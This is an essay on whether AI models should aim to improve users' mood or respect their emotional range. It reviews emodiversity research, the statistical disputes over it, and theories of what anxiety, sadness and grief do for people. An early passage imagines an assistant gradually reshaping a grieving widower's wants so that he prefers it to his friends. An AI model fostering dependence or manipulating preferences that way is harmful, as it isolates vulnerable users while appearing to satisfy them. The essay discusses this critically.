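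Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits its models to improving mood, widening emotional range or raising a flourishing score. Both companies' documents appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection. They differ mainly in how much of its own view the company adds, since Anthropic says more about what is good for people and OpenAI more about following their intentions. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is fairly easy, because most people who send one at midnight can predict that they will regret it. The widower's case is harder, because nobody knows whether he will be glad in a year that he spent tonight with the photographs. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully reflect its document.

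### Wants that the product has shaped

The usual worry about serving people's wants is that bad circumstances may have produced those wants. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such adaptive preferences to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in long-term poverty may learn to want little and be satisfied with it. Their saying they are content is a poor reason to leave them as they are.

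An AI that talks to someone every day can change what they want much faster than poverty does. In the first month, the widower wants to feel close to his old friends again. The assistant is always free, never tires of the subject and never mentions its own troubles. By the sixth month, he finds his friends hard work and wants only his evening conversation with the assistant, which he gets. Anyone comparing his wants with his feelings would conclude that things were going very well. He might even endorse this on reflection, because by then he would have lost the habit of friendship.

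Laukkonen and colleagues argue against training AI on preferences alone because preferences are unstable, and note that people may prefer flattery to truth. Someone who wants users to set the aim could reply that developers should protect how preferences form. Developers could avoid rewarding an assistant for any change in what its users want. They could ask people about their aims before they start using the assistant and again after a few weeks without it. They could also tell users how the assistant tends to affect people like them, then check whether they still want the same things.

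These safeguards would help, but developers can't simply hold people to their original wishes, because grief changes what people want and should be allowed to. If the widower cares less about his old friends because he has joined a choir, the change is his own. To distinguish that from a change caused by the assistant, someone has to judge which influences are acceptable, and that judgement will draw on ideas about what is good for him.

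### Wanting relief, or not wanting it

A person in great distress may only want it to stop. That isn't irrational, and the view doesn't require the assistant to insist on long reflection before helping. If the widower calls at three in the morning, crying too hard to breathe, the assistant can help him calm down and ask about his longer-term wishes another day.

Letting a person set the aim is harder when relief becomes a habit that defeats something else they want. Laukkonen and colleagues think models should, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with long-term goals users have stated. This works if the user has stated such goals. If a grieving man has never said how he wants to grieve, the assistant can do little more than mention what he may be overlooking and leave the choice to him.

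Someone at risk of suicide is an exception. Anthropic treats conversations about suicide and self-harm as an area needing its own safeguards, and few people who favour user control would object. But anyone who accepts this exception also accepts that outsiders sometimes decide whose reflection counts. Defenders of user control can limit the exception to serious, immediate danger, where a mistake can't be undone. It would then be hard to extend to every user who is making himself sadder than he needs to be.

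Depression raises the opposite problem, because it may change which feelings a person seeks. In experiments published in 2015, Yael Millgram, Tamir and colleagues found that clinically depressed people were more likely than others to choose sad pictures and music. In another study, depressed participants were more likely to think about pictures in ways that maintained or increased their sadness. An assistant that went along with such choices might help keep someone ill.

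When Sunkyung Yoon and colleagues repeated the music experiment in 2020, depressed participants tended to say they found sad music calming, so they may have chosen it to feel calm rather than to feel sad. Choosing a song is also weak evidence of how someone wants to feel in general. Still, some depressed people might want to stay sad because happiness has come to feel unfamiliar or undeserved. The assistant would then need a reason to favor the wishes they have when well over their current ones.

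People who have been depressed before can tell an assistant in advance how to respond if the depression returns. During a good spell, a woman might instruct it to encourage her to go out if she stops answering messages, and to ignore her when she says there is no point. This is a strong form of consent to being guided. It isn't available to someone who has been depressed for as long as they can remember, or who has just become depressed for the first time.

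Treating every unusual wish as a symptom would be an equally serious mistake. About a tenth of the students in Tamir and colleagues' study wanted more unpleasant emotion than they had, and someone brought up to think that great happiness invites misfortune may be quite healthy. An assistant that assumed every healthy person wants to feel as good as possible would misread these people and impose the goal of positive feelings on them as if it were treatment.

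### Someone has to choose the default

Most people will never tell an assistant how they want to feel. The widower may first open it to ask about his boiler, mention that his wife always dealt with it, and start to cry. The assistant has to respond before it knows how he wants to feel. If it returns to the boiler, it gives him a distraction he hasn't asked for, but if it asks about his wife, it invites grief he may have been trying to put off until the evening.

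An assistant could ask each user which aim they prefer, but labelling the options "comfort" and "honest reflection" on a settings page would influence the answer. Many people would also leave the setting alone, so the default would determine how the assistant treats most users. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that there is no neutral standpoint, and that any attempt at alignment starts from some culture's point of view.

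They favour spreading the choice among many institutions and communities, so that no single company's values become everyone's default. They also describe attempts to consult the public. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with Anthropic to have a representative group of about 1,000 people draft principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did as well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where respondents disagreed with it, but rejected some proposals as too risky. Consultation makes a default easier to defend to the public, but a particular mourner can still hate the style of comfort that most people prefer.

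Some defaults are also easier for users to notice and change than others. If the assistant asks a short question about the widower's wife and he doesn't want to talk, he can say so and get his boiler fixed. If it quietly steers him away from talking about her for months, he may never notice. People who want him to set the aim therefore have a reason to prefer defaults that he can see and reverse. They also have a reason to care what sadness does for people and whether varied emotions protect health, because the assistant has to act on some view of these questions until he says what he wants.

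## Does emotional variety predict health once average mood is known?

If varied emotions protect people's health, an assistant has a medical reason to leave room for the widower's sadness before he has said how he wants to feel. But people who feel many different emotions may be healthier only because they feel more of the pleasant ones. Researchers therefore look for incremental prediction, which is how much a measure improves the prediction of an outcome once simpler measures are included.

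### How the variety index works

Most studies of emodiversity use a formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948 and ecologists later adopted:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is one emotion's share of all the emotion a person reports, and ln is the natural logarithm. To find H, researchers multiply each share by its logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign, because the logarithm of a fraction is negative.

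In the example from Quoidbach and colleagues, the person with three moments of joy has one emotion with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so H is 0. The person with two moments of joy and one of contentment has shares of 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying each share by its logarithm gives −0.27 and −0.37, and H is their sum with the sign reversed, 0.64. The person with two moments of joy and one of anxiety also has an H of 0.64, because the shares are the same.

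Partly because the formula ignores whether an emotion is pleasant, researchers often calculate one score for pleasant emotions (positive variety) and another for unpleasant ones (negative variety). Someone who feels every emotion on the list equally often gets the highest possible score, which is the natural logarithm of the number of emotions, or 2.20 for nine and 2.89 for eighteen. Overall frequency doesn't affect the score, so a woman who feels each of nine unpleasant emotions equally rarely has the same negative variety as someone who feels all nine most of the time.

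The score also depends on word choice. One questionnaire in the original research listed anger, irritation and being upset as three separate emotions. A man who was furious about a parking ticket might report all three equally and score 1.10, while another who reported only anger would score 0, though they may have felt much the same.

### The original studies

Quoidbach and colleagues published the first two studies of emodiversity in 2014. For one, they recruited 35,844 people through the website of a French television series about happiness. Participants answered questions about 18 emotions and nine questions about symptoms of depression. The researchers used regression, a method that estimates how strongly each predictor is associated with an outcome while holding the other predictors constant.

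People with more varied emotions were slightly less depressed than others with the same average mood. A person one standard deviation higher in overall variety scored 0.07 standard deviations lower on depression, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 27. A person one standard deviation higher in average negative emotion scored 0.55 standard deviations higher, or about 2.2 points. Quoidbach and colleagues estimated that variety explained about 1% of the variation in depression between people. The link between variety and depression remained after they accounted for age, gender and personality.

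In the analysis of pleasant emotions alone, positive variety explained about 1.2% of the differences that the other predictors left unexplained, and average positive emotion explained about 4.4%. Variety's coefficient made it look much more important, at −.36 compared with −.40 for average positive emotion. But coefficients can mislead when two predictors overlap, as these do, so the percentages are a better guide.

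The researchers themselves also noted that depression has typical emotions, such as sadness and guilt, and that people who aren't depressed may feel different ones. In that case a narrow emotional life would be part of being depressed, so a link between the two would be unsurprising.

Their second study avoided this problem by using medical records. A Belgian health insurer sent a questionnaire to 10,000 members, and the analysis included 1,273 of those who answered. The insurer supplied records of each person's doctor visits, days in hospital and medication over the previous 11 years. People with more varied emotions had used less of all three, again with average mood held constant. The average correlation was −.11, as strong as the one for exercise, while average positive emotion had no link with these outcomes.

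Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that emotional variety predicted physical health as well as or better than healthy eating and not smoking. But in this sample, smoking had no significant link with any of the health records, and people who ate healthily saw the doctor more often. Predicting these records better than smoking does means little if they don't reflect the harm smoking causes. The records also covered the years before the questionnaire, so the study shows that past illness goes with less emotional variety later. Years of pain and hospital appointments could easily leave someone with less to feel amused or enthusiastic about.

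### Is the effect a statistical artifact?

In 2017 the psychologists Nick Brown and James Coyne argued that the findings might be artifacts of the calculations. Their main objections were that the formula doesn't suit emotion questionnaires, that the analysis lacked a proper hierarchical regression, and that some of the results were suppression effects.

Ecologists apply Shannon's formula to counts, such as 40 oaks and 20 birches in a wood. Questionnaire answers aren't counts, and someone who answers 4 for joy and 2 for pride hasn't necessarily felt joy twice as often. The formula's result also depends on which number stands for "never". Quoidbach and colleagues used 0, but some later researchers have used 1. The table shows the results with each number for four people rating nine unpleasant emotions on a five-point scale.

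| Answers | Score if "never" is 0 | Score if "never" is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" to all nine | 0 | 2.20 |
| Anxiety "most of the time", the rest "never" | 0 | 1.95 |
| Four emotions "most of the time", the rest "never" | 1.39 | 1.93 |
| All nine "most of the time" | 2.20 | 2.20 |

If "never" is scored as 1, a person who feels no unpleasant emotions gets the highest possible score for negative variety, and a person who feels only anxiety scores slightly higher than one who feels four unpleasant emotions. Studies that score answers differently therefore measure different things, even if they use the same formula.

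A hierarchical regression adds predictors in steps. Researchers first see how well age, gender and similar facts predict depression, then add average mood, and finally variety. The improvement at the last step is what variety contributes. If they add all the predictors at once, readers see a coefficient for variety but can't see how little variety improves the prediction.

Suppression is harder to spot. An engineering school might predict which students will do well from a reading test and a maths test made up entirely of word problems. A good score on the word problems takes both mathematical ability and good reading. Reading scores alone may predict nothing. But among students with the same score on the word problems, the weaker readers must be better at maths, because they did equally well despite reading less well. In a regression with both tests, good reading will therefore appear to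 go with worse engineering. The calculation is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that students should read less.

Something similar can happen with negative variety, because people who feel more unpleasant emotion usually feel more kinds of it. In the Belgian study, the coefficients for medication were −.22 for negative variety and .22 for average negative emotion. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, these would cancel out, and the predicted amount of medication would be average. The apparent benefit of variety comes from comparing people who have the same amount of unpleasant feeling but spread it differently. It doesn't follow that feeling an extra kind of distress would make someone healthier, since that would normally add to the amount as well.

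The original team rejected both the theoretical and the statistical criticisms in *Robust, replicable, and theoretically-grounded* (Quoidbach, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2018). According to *Associations between caregiver‐adolescent emodiversity and internalizing symptoms* (Lougheed, Loveridge and colleagues, 2024), the team pointed out that psychologists had used Shannon's formula on many kinds of data for decades. The team also found the link between variety in negative emotions and better physical health in a new sample, whose participants were not asked about pleasant emotions.

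The new sample makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. It doesn't settle the dispute about suppression, because suppression effects can replicate as reliably as any others, just as the engineering school would get the same odd result about reading every year. Brown and Coyne's objection is weaker for positive variety, which often goes with better health before any adjustment for mood. The main doubt there is whether researchers can learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from average mood.

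### Variety among pleasant emotions

The largest diary study offers some evidence that positive variety is linked to better health. Urban-Wojcik and colleagues calculated a variety score for each of the eight diary days and averaged the scores. With average mood held constant, people with more positive variety had fewer symptoms of anxiety and fewer physical complaints such as headaches and joint pain. They also had fewer symptoms of depression on one questionnaire, though not on a second.

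This study did use a hierarchical regression, in which facts such as age, gender and education accounted for 4% of the differences in depression on the first questionnaire. Adding average mood raised this to 31%, and adding positive and negative variety together raised it to 34%. This last increase of three percentage points is larger than the one Quoidbach and colleagues found, and with over 1,300 people in the analysis, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

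But a low score for positive variety was unusual in this group. The average was 2.45 out of a possible 2.56, so on a typical day most people reported nearly all of the 13 pleasant emotions in similar amounts. Someone who scored well below average probably didn't report several of them at all. Loss of pleasure is a main symptom of depression, so the score may have measured the illness rather than something that protects against it.

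Evidence from smaller studies is less favourable. Urban-Wojcik and colleagues describe two 2018 studies by Anthony Ong, Lizbeth Benson and others. In one, people who felt a wider variety of positive emotions had less inflammation. In the other, people with more of this variety reported better physical health, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis included average mood and age. Lougheed and colleagues had 175 pairs of Canadian teenagers and caregivers keep diaries for two weeks, and caregivers who felt a wider variety of positive emotions had more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

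The most recent study, *Emodiversity Among U.S. Emerging Adults* (Wright, Jones and Johnson, 2026), surveyed 1,411 students at one American university. Before any adjustment, students with more varied positive emotions did better on eight of ten measures, including life satisfaction, stress and loneliness. After adjustment for average positive emotion, five of those eight links disappeared and the other three reversed. Among students with the same average level of positive emotion, those with more variety were more stressed, anxious and lonely.

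Wright and colleagues describe this as support for positive variety, but their own regressions show the opposite. They attribute the reversal to statistical suppression. If they are right, concluding that variety makes students lonely would be as wrong as concluding from the Belgian study that variety keeps people out of hospital.

The researchers then followed 274 other students for three months to see whether variety came before changes in health. Positive variety at the start predicted none of the later outcomes once they accounted for students' average positive emotion and how they were doing at the start. Positive variety therefore remains unproven as an early sign of better health. Even if it were proven, it would not be a reason to want more sadness, because it concerns only positive emotions.

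### Variety among unpleasant emotions

Variety in negative emotions matters more to the dispute between good mood and emotional range, and findings conflict on whether it is linked to better or worse health. Quoidbach and colleagues found that people with more of it had better mental and physical health. Urban-Wojcik and colleagues expected to confirm this, but in their diary study, people with more variety in negative emotions had more depression, anxiety and physical symptoms, even with average mood held constant.

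Much of the disagreement may come from how little unpleasant emotion the diarists reported. Their average was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most answers must have been "none of the time". When people start from zero, each new unpleasant emotion raises both the amount and the variety. The two measures correlated at .86, and once the analysis included variety, average negative emotion no longer predicted depression. Negative variety may therefore have been mainly another measure of how bad people's days were.

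A variety score also depends on the period it covers. If a woman feels only anger on Monday, only sadness on Tuesday and only fear on Wednesday, her negative variety is 0 on each day but could be as high as 1.10 over the three days together. Urban-Wojcik and colleagues averaged daily scores, whereas participants in the original studies reported how often they felt each emotion in general. This woman's emotional life would therefore count as narrow in the diary study but varied on a questionnaire. Urban-Wojcik and colleagues also calculated negative variety over the whole eight days. These scores correlated at .76 with the daily averages, so the choice of method would change many people's rankings.

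The diary study did link negative variety to one benefit, better scores on tests of executive function, which covers abilities such as holding information in mind and switching between tasks. But this link appeared only when the analysis included average negative emotion. Without it, the link was slightly negative and not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may be a statistical suppression effect. Even if the link is real, people with better executive function may just be better at noticing and describing what they feel.

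Similarly, Benson and colleagues found that people with a greater variety of negative emotions reported better health only when the analysis included average mood and age. Ong and colleagues found no link between the variety of negative emotions and inflammation. Wright and colleagues mention a small study in which people with clinical depression had a greater variety of negative emotions than others.

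Few studies have tested whether negative variety predicts later health. In Wright and colleagues' three-month study, students with more negative variety later had higher life satisfaction and less depression and anxiety, after adjustment for their starting levels. This is the best evidence that negative variety comes before better health, but the questionnaire scored "never" as 1, so a student who felt none of the unpleasant emotions would apparently get the highest score for variety. Scores also hardly differed between students, averaging 2.12 out of 2.20 in the larger survey, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Adjusting for average negative emotion doesn't fully solve the scoring problem, because people who feel almost no unpleasant emotions and people who feel all of them can both score high.

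A longer study found no such benefit. In *Lower Emotional Complexity as a Prospective Predictor of Psychopathology in Adolescents* (2022), Schreuder, Wichers and colleagues had 401 young people in Belgium, mostly in their teens, rate eight unpleasant emotions ten times a day for six days. A year later, they checked whether each participant's psychological symptoms had improved or stayed low, or had worsened or stayed high. Variety in unpleasant emotions didn't predict which of these two groups a participant fell into. But this study also gave the lowest answer a score of 1, so its variety scores have the same defect. The null result is therefore weak evidence against variety.

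Schreuder and colleagues also tested granularity, the ability to tell similar emotions apart. Young people one standard deviation above average in granularity had a 74% chance of a good outcome, compared with 67% for those with average granularity. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how intense people's unpleasant emotions were. They concluded that simple averages might be enough to predict who would do well.

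The narrower claim that negative variety may help people who already feel bad much of the time has held up better. In the French study, negative variety was linked to lower depression several times more strongly among people with a lot of negative emotion (−.33) than among those with little (−.06). Lougheed and colleagues report that Benson's team found something similar for physical health, and that a study of Canadian undergraduates found it for depression, anxiety and wellbeing. As a possible reason, Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that prolonged sadness can make people withdraw from the world, but someone who is also angry might stay engaged.

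For the widower, this could mean that a month of sadness, anger and worry is less dangerous than a month of equally intense sadness alone. It wouldn't mean that he should feel angry as well as sad, because the amount of unpleasant emotion matters much more than its variety. On the French figures, a person one standard deviation above average in both would be at least half a standard deviation more depressed than average. The possible benefit comes from spreading the same distress across more emotions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that by adding new distress.

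### Pooling fifteen studies

Variety is one of many measures that researchers have devised to capture more than average mood. Others measure how much feelings swing, how long they last, or how closely different emotions rise and fall together. *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 measures, including average positive and negative affect, on data from 15 studies and 1,777 people. Participants had rated their emotions daily or several times a day and answered questions about life satisfaction, depression or symptoms of borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships.

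Many of the measures overlapped heavily. Positive and negative variety each rose with the average level of the corresponding emotions, and measures of how much feelings varied over time were close to interchangeable. After the researchers accounted for average positive and negative affect, no other measure explained more than 2% of the differences in depression or 3% of those in life satisfaction. For borderline symptoms, the maximum was 7%, but it fell to 2% after they also accounted for the standard deviation, a simple measure of how much a person's feelings vary around their average.

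The researchers also tested how well different sets of measures predicted the score of a person left out of the analysis. They fitted a formula to everyone else in the study, used it to predict that person's score, and repeated this for each participant. The table shows the share of the variation in people's scores that each set predicted, averaged across the studies.

| Outcome | Averages only | Averages and standard deviations | All 16 measures available |
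|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

Having more measures to choose from made predictions of depression and life satisfaction slightly worse, because a more complicated formula fits quirks of one group that other people don't share. Knowing how much people's feelings varied improved predictions only for borderline symptoms, where more variation in unpleasant feeling went with more symptoms. These results give little support to the idea that an AI should favour emotional range in the sense of bigger ups and downs.

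The test of variety was limited, despite its many participants. Dejonckheere and colleagues measured variety with the Gini coefficient rather than Shannon's formula. The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, is low when a person feels several emotions about equally often and high when one or two dominate. They counted an emotion as present if its rating was above 10% of the scale, and found the same results with cut-offs of 5% and 20%. More importantly, each study asked about only two to five pleasant emotions and three to five unpleasant ones. For pleasant emotions, several asked only whether people felt happy and relaxed. A measure of variety is unlikely to show its value with only two emotions.

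The outcomes were also psychological, and researchers measured them at around the same time as the emotions. The results therefore provide little evidence about physical health or about who will become ill later. Dejonckheere and colleagues add that measures of emotional change can still help describe a person's emotional life, even if they don't improve predictions of wellbeing.

A later preprint, *Do complex affect dynamics improve predictions of psychological and behavioral outcomes?*, repeats the test in a single group of 314 adults who rated their emotions daily for 28 days. It covers 117 outcomes, including measures based on daily reports of stress, sleep and alcohol use. None of the complex measures, including the Gini coefficient, improved the predictions by more than 5.3% beyond averages and standard deviations. This extends the earlier result to many more outcomes, but the questionnaire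 had only ten emotion words, so it was again a limited test of variety. The diary study by Urban-Wojcik and colleagues was a better test because it included 27 emotions, but the gain for depression was still only three percentage points.

### What would show that variety causes health

None of these studies changed anyone's emotions, so they can't show that variety improves health. Even if illness doesn't narrow what people feel, a third factor, such as an active life, could produce both good health and varied emotions. Wright and colleagues cite research in which people who did more kinds of activity each day had more varied emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant. A woman who swims, sings in a choir and looks after her grandchildren may be healthy because of the swimming and the company, rather than because her emotions are varied.

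Kosakowski and Kaczmarek tested emodiversity in an experiment that used film clips and an unfair split of money. A random quarter of the students watched 12 minutes of mixed pleasant and unpleasant clips, while the others watched only pleasant, only unpleasant or only neutral ones. The mixed clips led to better results than the unpleasant ones, but no better than the pleasant or neutral ones. Students who had felt more varied emotions over the previous month were no more likely to accept the money, and their physical responses were no different.

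Average mood alone can explain this pattern. The unpleasant clips lowered students' mood considerably, while the mixed clips left it about the same. The groups also didn't separate variety from pleasantness very well. The unpleasant clips were chosen to produce fear, anger, disgust and sadness, and the pleasant ones only amusement and tenderness. By Shannon's formula, the unpleasant set would score 1.33 for variety and the pleasant set 0.64, though both were supposed to be one-sided. And a decision about a small sum of money after 12 minutes of film is almost no evidence about health.

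A better experiment would change variety while keeping average mood the same. Researchers could randomly assign people to two programmes of enjoyable activities lasting several months. One would aim mostly at a single pleasant emotion, such as amusement, and the other would spread the same amount of enjoyment across amusement, awe, pride and affection. Participants would report their emotions when prompted by phone, so the researchers could check whether the groups differed in variety but not in average mood. After a year or two, the researchers would compare medical records and assessments by clinicians who didn't know which programme each person had followed. They would need to repeat the experiment with different activities, because an awe-inspiring hike, for example, might improve health mainly through exercise.

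Such an experiment is harder to justify for unpleasant emotions, because nobody should make healthy people ashamed and frightened for months. Researchers could instead recruit people whose distress consists almost entirely of one emotion and offer them all the same hours of support. For half of them, that support would include help noticing other reactions they might have been ignoring, such as anger in someone who reports only sadness. If that half's total distress stayed the same but became more varied, and their health then improved more than the other group's, there would be much stronger evidence that negative variety benefits health. Even then, the training might have worked by teaching people to tell their emotions apart, so the researchers would have to measure granularity too.

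Either experiment would have to be large. If variety reduces depression by as much as the French study suggests, a programme that raised variety by one standard deviation, which would be a big change, would lower depression by only 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

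## What sadness, anxiety and grief do for people

A variety score treats anxiety, sadness and grief as interchangeable, but people who defend unpleasant feelings usually think each has its own function. They say anxiety keeps people out of danger and sadness stops them wasting effort. Grief is harder to explain, though several theories give it a use too. If they are right, an assistant that removes these feelings may also remove some protection.

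Most of the theories are evolutionary. In these theories, an emotion has a function if it spread because it helped our ancestors survive and have children. An emotion could do that without being good for the person who feels it, as Pearce says of sadness and anxiety. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective* (Hollon, Andrews and Thomson, 2021) gives the example of men who take risks and die young but leave children behind. So proving that a feeling has a function would not show whether it does the widower any good.

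The clearest experiment, described by Hollon and colleagues, concerns physical pain. Researchers injured some squid under anaesthetic and others without it, left a third group uninjured, and put them all in tanks with hungry sea bass six hours later. Squid injured without anaesthetic began evading the fish sooner than uninjured squid did. Squid injured under anaesthetic didn't, and the sea bass ate more of them than of any other group. This separates the effect of the pain from the effect of the injury. Nobody can do the same with human grief, so the theories below rest on weaker evidence.

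### Anxiety and the smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains groundless anxiety by comparing it to a smoke alarm. People tolerate an alarm that goes off when they burn toast because the noise is a minor nuisance and a missed fire could kill them. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this reasoning to someone who hears a noise that might be a lion and has to decide whether to run.

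Running costs the same amount, C, whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and a much larger amount, H, if there is one. If the chance of a lion is p, staying costs p × H on average, so it is better to run whenever C is less than p × H. Dividing both sides by H gives the rule:

p > C / H

In Nesse's example, running uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. This assumes that running gives complete protection. Nesse's more general version, in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), counts only the harm that the response prevents. If running prevented half the harm, the threshold would rise to 1 in 50.

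When the chance of a lion is exactly 1 in 100, 99 of every 100 runs are unnecessary. The share across all runs is lower, because animals also run from noises that are much more likely to mean a lion. In an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse calculates the overall share. He assumes that signs such as noises vary in strength, and that dangerous ones are stronger on average but overlap with harmless ones. The table shows the results when an animal sets the best threshold for running. The third column gives the difference in strength between the average dangerous sign and the average harmless one, in standard deviations.

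| Harm compared with cost of reacting | Share of signs that are dangerous | Gap | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 2 | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 2 | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 4 | 65% |

All four animals do as well as they can with the information they have, yet at least a third of their alarms are false. False alarms become more common as the possible harm grows, as real danger becomes rarer, and as danger becomes harder to recognise.

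Anxiety also comes in degrees, and again it is safer to have too much than too little. In one of Nesse's illustrations, each extra unit of a defence does the same harm to the animal but prevents less harm than the unit before. By his formulas, three units too few would add about five times as much to the total harm as three units too many. An animal that can't judge a danger exactly should therefore be somewhat more anxious than the danger seems to warrant.

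These numbers are invented, and Nesse says he could find no measurements of how signs of real danger overlap with harmless ones. So the principle shows that a healthy person can have many false alarms, but not that any particular person's anxiety is set at the right level.

### Do anxious people live longer?

The best-known human evidence comes from a 2006 study by Lee and colleagues of people born in Britain in one week of March 1946. When the children were 13, their teachers rated how anxious each one was. *The risks of unconcern* (Ristvedt, 2024) gives the results for 4,070 of them. By the age of 25, accidents had killed 16 of the 2,222 whose teachers had called them not at all anxious, and 2 of the 1,848 whose teachers had called them somewhat or very anxious.

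Nearly all the dead were male. Calm boys died in accidents at about ten times the rate of anxious boys, but the margin of error ran from 1.4 to 79 times. Only one anxious boy had died, so a second death would have roughly halved the ratio. One girl died in each group. Injuries are a better guide, because the survivors reported over 3,000 accidents that needed hospital treatment. Calm boys had 11.6 of these accidents a year per 100 boys, and anxious boys had 10.3. Calm and anxious girls hardly differed. If anxiety protected the boys, it seems to have prevented a modest share of ordinary accidents.

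The protection didn't last, either. The British Psychological Society reported that after age 25 the more anxious people had higher death rates than the calmer ones, because more of them died of illness.

Later studies give little sign of a general survival benefit. *Health behaviors, health, sociodemographic factors, and school success in adolescence* followed 47,326 Finnish teenagers for an average of 26 years. Girls who reported two or more symptoms of stress a day were over twice as likely to die of an injury. This doesn't flatly contradict the British study, because stress isn't the same as the cautious temperament that the British teachers may have noticed, and the injury deaths may include suicides. *Increased mortality among people with anxiety disorders* found higher death rates among people born in Denmark between 1955 and 2006 who had needed psychiatric care for anxiety. Depression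 may explain part of such findings. Russell, Minhas and colleagues (2023), in *The risk of all-cause mortality associated with anxiety*, say that research on the question conflicts partly because many studies didn't properly allow for depression.

Ristvedt's own research looks at one way too little worry could be dangerous. He asked 69 people with rectal cancer how long they had noticed symptoms before suspecting something serious. The least cautious third took a median of 30 weeks, compared with 9 weeks for the middle third and 12 for the most cautious. In a larger study that included colon cancer, less anxious men took 17 weeks and more anxious men took 2. Among women, the more anxious took longer, 26 weeks compared with 9, perhaps because they put vague symptoms down to stress. Someone who feels anxious most days may find it hard to notice a new reason for anxiety. The patients described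 their personalities after the diagnosis, and the diagnosis could have changed how anxious they were.

Nesse suggests that a panic attack can also make the next one more likely, because people react to the false alarm as if they had met a real danger. Some then stay at home and never learn that the shops are safe. Therapists treat simple phobias by keeping people near what they fear, which Nesse says works reliably if it lasts many minutes or hours but not if it is brief. So if a woman panicked in a supermarket and an AI assistant calmly guided her out after two minutes, she would feel better at once but might be more frightened next time.

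### Sadness as a reason to stop

Sadness has a less obvious use than fear, since it usually comes after the damage. *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations* (Turner, 2024) argues that the function of low mood is to limit how much effort people spend when their circumstances are unpromising. A man who has applied for ninety acting jobs might feel too low to apply for another. If no theatre is ever going to hire him, his low mood saves him wasted effort and may push him towards a different career.

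Infant monkeys taken from their mothers behave roughly as this theory would predict. *On the nature of grief* (Dashti and Goncalves, 2026) describes how the infants first call and search, then become still and withdrawn. They still respond quickly to food or to an attack, so they aren't simply tired. Infants left in their home cage give up searching sooner than infants moved somewhere strange. That makes sense if infants at home have a good chance of being found by waiting, while those in a strange place have to look for somewhere they know.

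There is better evidence that letting go of goals helps people than that sadness makes them let go. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. People who let go of goals more readily had less stress (a correlation of −.25), less anxiety (−.21) and less depression (−.14). Letting go had almost no link with positive wellbeing (−.03), but people who took up new goals more readily had more of it (.26).

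But unpleasant feelings didn't predict letting go. The correlation was −.10, which is opposite to the theory's prediction and not clearly different from zero. People let go more often when someone had told them the goal didn't suit them (.45, from only three results) or when they felt torn about whether to continue (.36). Pleasant feelings and optimism were correlated with taking up new goals (.35). Based on these figures, giving the actor honest information about his prospects and some help finding another career seems more useful than leaving him sad.

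The result isn't decisive, because most of the studies used questionnaires about people's general habits. These show whether gloomy people give up more than cheerful people, but the theory is about how one person responds when one project fails. Even if sadness makes people give up, giving up may be a mistake. *You have to let go sometimes* notes that people often can't tell whether a goal is attainable, so it is unclear when letting go is the better choice.

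### Does sadness improve thinking?

The psychologist Joseph Forgas has argued that mild sadness makes people more attentive and less gullible. In one of his studies, researchers put ten small objects on the counter of a Sydney shop and asked customers on their way out what they had seen. Customers remembered more on cold, rainy days, when the shop played sad music, than on sunny days, when it played cheerful music. In another study, Forgas and East showed people a happy, neutral or sad film and then interviews with people who denied a theft, some of whom were lying. Viewers of the sad film were better at spotting the liars, and viewers of the happy film were more trusting. Both results fit research reviewed by Lyubomirsky and colleagues, in which people in a good mood were sometimes worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

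The moods in these experiments were mild and lasted minutes. People who shop in the rain may also differ from people who shop in the sun. A suspicious person risks doubting honest friends as well as liars. The experiments could justify not cheering someone up just before he signs a contract, but they provide little evidence about sadness that lasts for weeks.

A bolder claim, known as depressive realism, is that depressed people see the world more accurately than others. It comes from a 1979 experiment in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a green light. When they had no control, depressed students tended to realise this, while the others thought they had some. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes a 2022 attempt by Dev, Moore and colleagues to reproduce the result with about 250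 online workers and 134 students. Each person chose whether to press a button in 40 rounds and then estimated their control. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more. Among the students, depression made little difference. Depression also had no effect on how well people estimated their own scores on an intelligence test.

InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports some dispute over whether this was a direct replication, because the researchers changed parts of the method. But the earlier evidence was already weak. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which depressed people overestimated their control by 0.53 standard deviations and non-depressed people by 0.60. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, depressed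 people press the button less often, so they see fewer coincidences between pressing it and the light coming on. They may have avoided the illusion in the original study because they pressed less, without having any special insight.

### Rumination as problem-solving

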